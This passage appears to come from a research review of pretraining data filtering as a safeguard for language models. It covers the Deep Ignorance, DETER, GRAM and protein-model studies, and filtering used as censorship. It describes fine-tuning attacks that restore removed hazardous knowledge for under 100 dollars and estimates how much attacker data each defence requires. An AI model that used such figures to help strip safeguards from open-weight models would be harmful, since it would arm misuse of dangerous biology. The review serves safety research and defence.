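Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that a model has to know a subject to refuse questions about it. They trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and did not refuse noticeably more of the other questions. The model with medical documents removed refused other questions almost as often as health questions. The researchers suspect that a token-filtered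 model learns to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. If so, it could not apply different rules to two subjects that are both missing from its training data.

### What it costs to restore the knowledge

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one fine-tuning run to attack the *Deep Ignorance* models takes close to ten hours on a single graphics processor and costs about 50 dollars. They estimate that anyone with suitable training text could reverse the safeguard for less than 100 dollars.

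Maiwald and colleagues' own study, from October 2026, tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences as ordinary language models learn from text. Biologists use these models to predict how proteins behave, and developers usually release the weights. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was again larger in larger models, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster with size than the filtered ones.

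Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the hardest task, the computation cost $47 to $79 for the largest model and less for the smaller ones. The restored models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins.

The study also gives mixed evidence on whether a model can rebuild missing knowledge from related science. When the researchers removed only some groups of viruses, a 650-million-parameter model got worse on those groups and stayed about as good on the rest, so knowledge of one group evidently did not make up for missing data on another. But a filtered 3-billion-parameter model recovered some ability when the researchers fine-tuned it only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. Its score for predicting measurements on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, where 1 is perfect agreement, closing 63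 percent of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead.

A developer can also train against the removed text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, first filtered out the 20 percent of the corpus that a classifier rated most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they took one step on the most medical documents in the opposite direction, changing the weights so that the model predicted those documents worse:

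new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the loss on medical text

Ordinary training subtracts this term. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker needed before each model predicted them as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. Here, unlearning is a method that developers apply to a filtered model after training.

| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter and unlearning | Document filter and DETER |
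|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, recovery took twenty times as much text with DETER as with filtering alone, and DETER's advantage grew with each increase in size. The amount of text needed is still small. The papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attack averaged about 6,200 tokens, and an attacker would need 16 papers of that length to undo the document filter and about 335 to undo DETER.

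These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 305 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. The models differ in size, but the difference in tests probably matters more. Glarou and Jaggi measure how much training it takes for the model's average loss on medical papers to match the unfiltered model's. A model can lower that loss quickly by learning the papers' vocabulary and style, well before it can answer exam questions about them. Their figures are therefore better for comparing defences than for estimating how much work an attacker would have to do.

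The studies also disagree about whether filtered knowledge is harder to restore in larger models. In the protein models, the number of tokens needed rose with size. With Glarou and Jaggi's document filter, it fell slightly, and Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation. Both the protein study and Rathi and Radford's found that filtering sets larger models back further before any attack. That advantage matters most when attackers cannot fine-tune the model, such as when users can reach it only through a company's website.

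When anyone can download a model, the protection from filtering depends largely on how easily an attacker can find data to restore the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than 200,000 dollars to create, and that a collection of truly dangerous documents could be harder to assemble. Maiwald and colleagues, however, point out that most of the relevant protein data is public. They conclude that filtering may need to be combined with controls on access to the data or the models, though they are somewhat encouraged that their models depended heavily on data from each virus family.

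### Lost science and imperfect labels

Filtering out dangerous biology also removes useful biology. Research on vaccines overlaps with research on the diseases they prevent, and more than half of the documents that the *Deep Ignorance* word list flagged in testing were harmless. Filtering barely changed scores on general exams, but those exams would not show whether a model had become less helpful to a virologist.

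Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. Instead of training the complete model from scratch, the company could train the filtered model on the missing subjects. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement that makes use of a weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use documents in its prompt. A company could connect the model to a specialist library only when a trusted user is logged in.

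Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM, adds a small block of weights to each layer for each sensitive subject. During training, virology text always updates the virology blocks but updates the shared weights only half the time. Switching off the virology blocks afterwards removes much of the model's virology knowledge. Developers can thus remove any combination of subjects after one training run, which takes a fifth of the compute needed to train five separate models. In an 800-million-parameter model, GRAM removed the targeted knowledge and kept the rest about as well as training separate models on filtered data did. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also confines unwanted knowledge to one part of a model. Developers of open-weight models would have to delete the blocks before release.

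Imperfect labels are a more basic problem. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random and found that even a few more errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively. This removes a larger share of the medical text than of everything else, and large models can learn other subjects from what is left, but it made every model somewhat worse at those subjects. Their classifier also came from models far more capable than the ones they were filtering for, an option the developer of the most capable model would not have.

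Classifier errors do more harm in DETER, because the classifier also decides which documents to train against. If it mislabels a harmless biology paper, DETER can remove the paper from the corpus and then train against it, pushing the model away from biology. When Roland and colleagues labelled only part of the sensitive data, GRAM removed the unwanted knowledge far better than filtering did.

### Small models and stand-in subjects

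The largest language model in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, and it had little knowledge to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it reached 50 percent on the original exam. Some experiments used medicine, children's stories and a public exam as substitutes for the knowledge that developers fear. Roland and colleagues used real dual-use subjects, but they measured how well models predict text about them, which is quite different from helping someone do harm. Maiwald and colleagues make the same point about their protein models.

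Researchers have good reason to work this way, since training a model on actually dangerous material to test a filter would create the danger they want to prevent. In three of the studies, filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter misses or from a handful of examples in its prompt. This is plausible, since Hubble's larger model needed fewer copies of a passage to memorize it. Even then, Rathi and Radford argue, a filtered model would have to work through the subject step by step in its written reasoning, which would give monitoring software more chances to detect the problem.

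Developers' filtering practices are hard to judge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves harm-specific detection to future work. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

### The same filters as tools of censorship

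The filtering methods that remove knowledge of virology from a model can also remove knowledge of a massacre or a political opinion. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that safety researchers have paid too little attention to this use of their methods. They cite reporting that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" information from training data and keep lists of banned keywords. The *Deep Ignorance* filter also starts with a keyword list. Censorship can affect models even when their developers didn't intend it. Some Western models give censored answers in Simplified Chinese because state control has shaped the text available in that language.

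Ball and Hackemann want researchers to keep working on filtering, though they acknowledge that it is the most demanding method they examine because it requires control of the whole training process and a great deal of computation. A government or company in a hurry can change a model's instructions with almost no effort. But filtering is also the most thorough method, since a model cannot reveal a fact it never learned unless someone supplies it later.

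Filtered knowledge can be restored, which worries safety researchers but offers some protection against censorship. A user can paste a banned article into the prompt, and a person with an open-weight model can train the missing history back in for a modest sum, but both must first know that something is missing. Someone who has never heard of a massacre will not look for it, whereas an attacker who wants dangerous biology knows what to look for. Filtering may therefore be more effective at censoring history than at keeping dangerous knowledge from attackers.

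Ball and Hackemann call for competition between models, better auditing, public education and more thought from researchers about how others could use their work. Filters against hazardous text are hard to audit because the surest way to show that a filter removed only dangerous documents would be to publish everything it removed, which would give attackers data for fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining that data to be attackers' main obstacle. The *Deep Ignorance* team released its code and models but withheld the text it had filtered out.
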